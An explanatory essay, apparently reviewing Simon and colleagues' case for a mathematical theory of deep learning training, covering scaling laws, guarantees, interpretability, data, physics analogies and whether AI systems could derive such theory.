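Recovering a known fact can be strong evidence for a theory that has nothing left to adjust, as with Bohr's calculation of Balmer's constant and the central flow's prediction of the oscillations at the edge of stability. It is weaker evidence for a scaling-law theory that can produce almost any exponent.

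Whether theory has been useful depends partly on what counts as theory. Simon and colleagues begin their list of practical benefits with empirical scaling laws, and in the interview Simon deliberately widens "theory" to include the relationships that companies' scaling teams measure. By that definition, theory has guided the design of some of the most expensive models. But developers used the scaling laws without a derivation, so their usefulness is evidence for the value of careful measurement rather than mathematical theory. Even without the scaling laws, the list includes hyperparameter scaling, some new optimisers, and a method based on very wide networks for tracing a model's behaviour back to its training examples.

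People also disagree about how much the hyperparameter rules matter. Simon says that developers used maximal update parameterisation widely around the time of GPT-4 and GPT-5, and that it now shapes how they think about scaling. Critics report that engineers find little use for such theory in language models. Neither side gives usage figures. The critics are right that a toy network is enough to derive the main rules, but this supports Simon's preference for simple arguments, and the idea of what to keep constant as a network widens came from the study of infinite width.

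### The case for guarantees

A law about average behaviour offers little protection when someone is looking for exceptions. Suppose a developer tries a million random inputs and sees no failures. The developer can then be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about three in a million. But an attacker who finds a single input that causes a failure can use it every time. Windows on Theory also compares early cryptography, before the work of Shannon and of Diffie and Hellman, to alchemy. The comparison suits the argument for guarantees, because a cipher has to resist attacks that its designer has never seen.

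The available guarantees often do not apply to real networks. The descent lemma, for example, gives no guarantee at the edge of stability, where full-batch training usually takes place. Classical learning theory gave complete guarantees for simple models, but Simon and colleagues note that neural networks train and generalise better than that theory can explain.

Simon and colleagues include rigorous foundations for AI safety among their goals. Average-case laws alone can't provide those foundations, but they can help theorists decide what to prove, as the error formula for kernel regression did. Where a failure would be dangerous, developers may have to choose a simpler system with a guarantee, even if a less well understood one performs better on average.

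### Mechanisms inside particular networks

Learning mechanics also leaves out much of what people want to know about a particular model. It describes broad properties of training, so it would not reveal which algorithm a network had learned, and it would not be enough on its own to audit a model. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to identify the learned algorithm by examining the parts of a trained network. They look for features, which represent something about the input, and circuits, which combine features to compute something new.

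Small networks that learn addition on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2, gave researchers a mechanism to explain before they had a general law. Interpretability researchers found that such networks can represent numbers with sines and cosines, which amounts to treating them as angles. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is a turn of 30°, so 9 becomes 270° and 5 becomes 150°. Their sum is 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, or 2. Researchers could tell from a falling test loss that the network had learned to add, but not that it did so by adding angles. Theorists have since studied why training produces this solution.

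Simon and colleagues welcome this work. They compare learning mechanics to physics, interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's outward behaviour to psychology. They accept that their theory alone will be too low-level to deal with meaning, but they hope it can test assumptions that interpretability researchers often make, such as that each feature corresponds to a direction in the network's internal space, or that only a small fraction of inputs activate it.

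They also hope that the study of training will explain mechanisms in networks the way evolution explains animal organs. This comparison is reasonable, but it weakens their case for insisting on quantitative theory. Darwin's theory used very little mathematics and was still a great advance.

### Is the missing theory about data?

Some critics think theorists have focused too much on the learning process. Sophisticated theory connects only weakly to the largest language models, and these critics take that as a sign that the explanation lies in the data.

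The no-free-lunch theorem supports part of this view. Suppose there are four possible inputs, each with the answer yes or no, and a learner has seen the answers to three. Of the 16 ways to assign the answers, two match what the learner has seen, and the fourth answer is yes in one and no in the other. Averaged over every possible task, no learner can do better than guessing on unseen inputs, so a network that generalises must exploit some structure in its data.

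But the learner matters too, since a program that only stores its training examples will not generalise from any data. Simon and colleagues therefore reply that the field needs theories of both data and learning. The best attempts at prediction support this view. Cagnetta and colleagues predicted the scaling exponent from the statistics of text, but they also had to assume something about how networks learn.

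A full theory of data may be impossible if human language has no short mathematical description. Simon and colleagues ask instead whether a few statistics are enough to predict what a model learns. They seem to be enough for some kernels, because Karkada and colleagues predicted learning curves mainly from how much images vary in each direction. Nobody has shown the same for a large language model.

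### Limits of the comparison with physics

Newton used Kepler's law to work out an unknown force. Deep learning researchers cannot use a law this way, because people wrote the basic rules of training. A law of training can only show which consequences of those rules are simple enough to be worth deriving. This weakens the historical argument for seeking laws first.

Fluid flow is a closer parallel, since engineers know the equations but find turbulent flow very hard to calculate. Simon and colleagues point to the Reynolds number, a fluid's speed times its density times the width of the pipe, divided by its viscosity. For water moving at 0.1 metres per second through a pipe 2 centimetres wide, the number is about 2,000, and the flow is usually smooth. At 1 metre per second it is about 20,000, and the flow is normally turbulent. An engineer can use this number to predict which kind of flow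 is likely without calculating the water's path.

Deep learning has an advantage over many other sciences because its experiments are cheap. In the interview, Simon contrasts deep learning with neuroscience, where theorists can write down any model they like but can measure very little of the brain. This advantage shrinks as networks grow and training costs more. Researchers can therefore test laws most thoroughly on small networks, although developers need those laws most for large ones.

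The networks that deep learning studies also change in a way that planets do not. Recht says that people adjust network designs until gradient descent or a similar optimiser can train them. An optimiser that lowers the training error faster can then give a worse test error, because nobody chose the design to suit it. A supposed law of learning may therefore partly reflect which designs people kept. The spacing of planets also looks regular partly because unstable systems do not last, but the conditions for a stable orbit stay the same, while developers can change how they select networks.

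Simon and colleagues regard the recent agreement on training methods as an advantage, since it makes large-scale results easier to reproduce. But because of this agreement, a law confirmed in hundreds of similar networks may have had only a few independent tests. Laws that hold across very different designs are more convincing. Simon and colleagues cite an example from diffusion models, which generate images from random noise. Transformers and convolutional networks produced nearly identical images when started from the same noise. The selection of designs can't easily explain such close agreement, though similar training data could.

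### Could AI systems find the explanations first?

If AI systems will soon explain deep learning, people may have little reason to work on the theory now. Simon and colleagues reply that theory is already useful. They also doubt that AI systems working in isolation will suddenly solve the problem, and they expect human experts to remain involved. They give no measurements to support this forecast.

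Deep learning is unusually convenient for AI systems to study because the experiments run on computers. The interview gives a small indication of what such systems could already do in 2026. Its host says that Josh Albrecht, Imbue's chief technology officer, runs about 100 AI agents at once and ships around 50,000 lines of code a week. These figures measure output rather than understanding, but running experiments takes a lot of code.

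Cheap AI labour would probably produce candidate laws faster than explanations, and the more formulas AI agents try, the more will fit the data by chance. Researchers would then depend even more on testing predictions under new conditions, and on derivations that limit which formulas are worth trying.

AI systems might also make proofs much easier to produce. Simon and colleagues would still have their main reason for preferring simple arguments, which is that other people have to understand a result before they can use it. They add that people will need a theory they can follow in order to oversee AI systems, unless they trust those systems to police themselves. If an AI system derived a law in a way no person could follow, the law would remain unexplained for the people relying on it.
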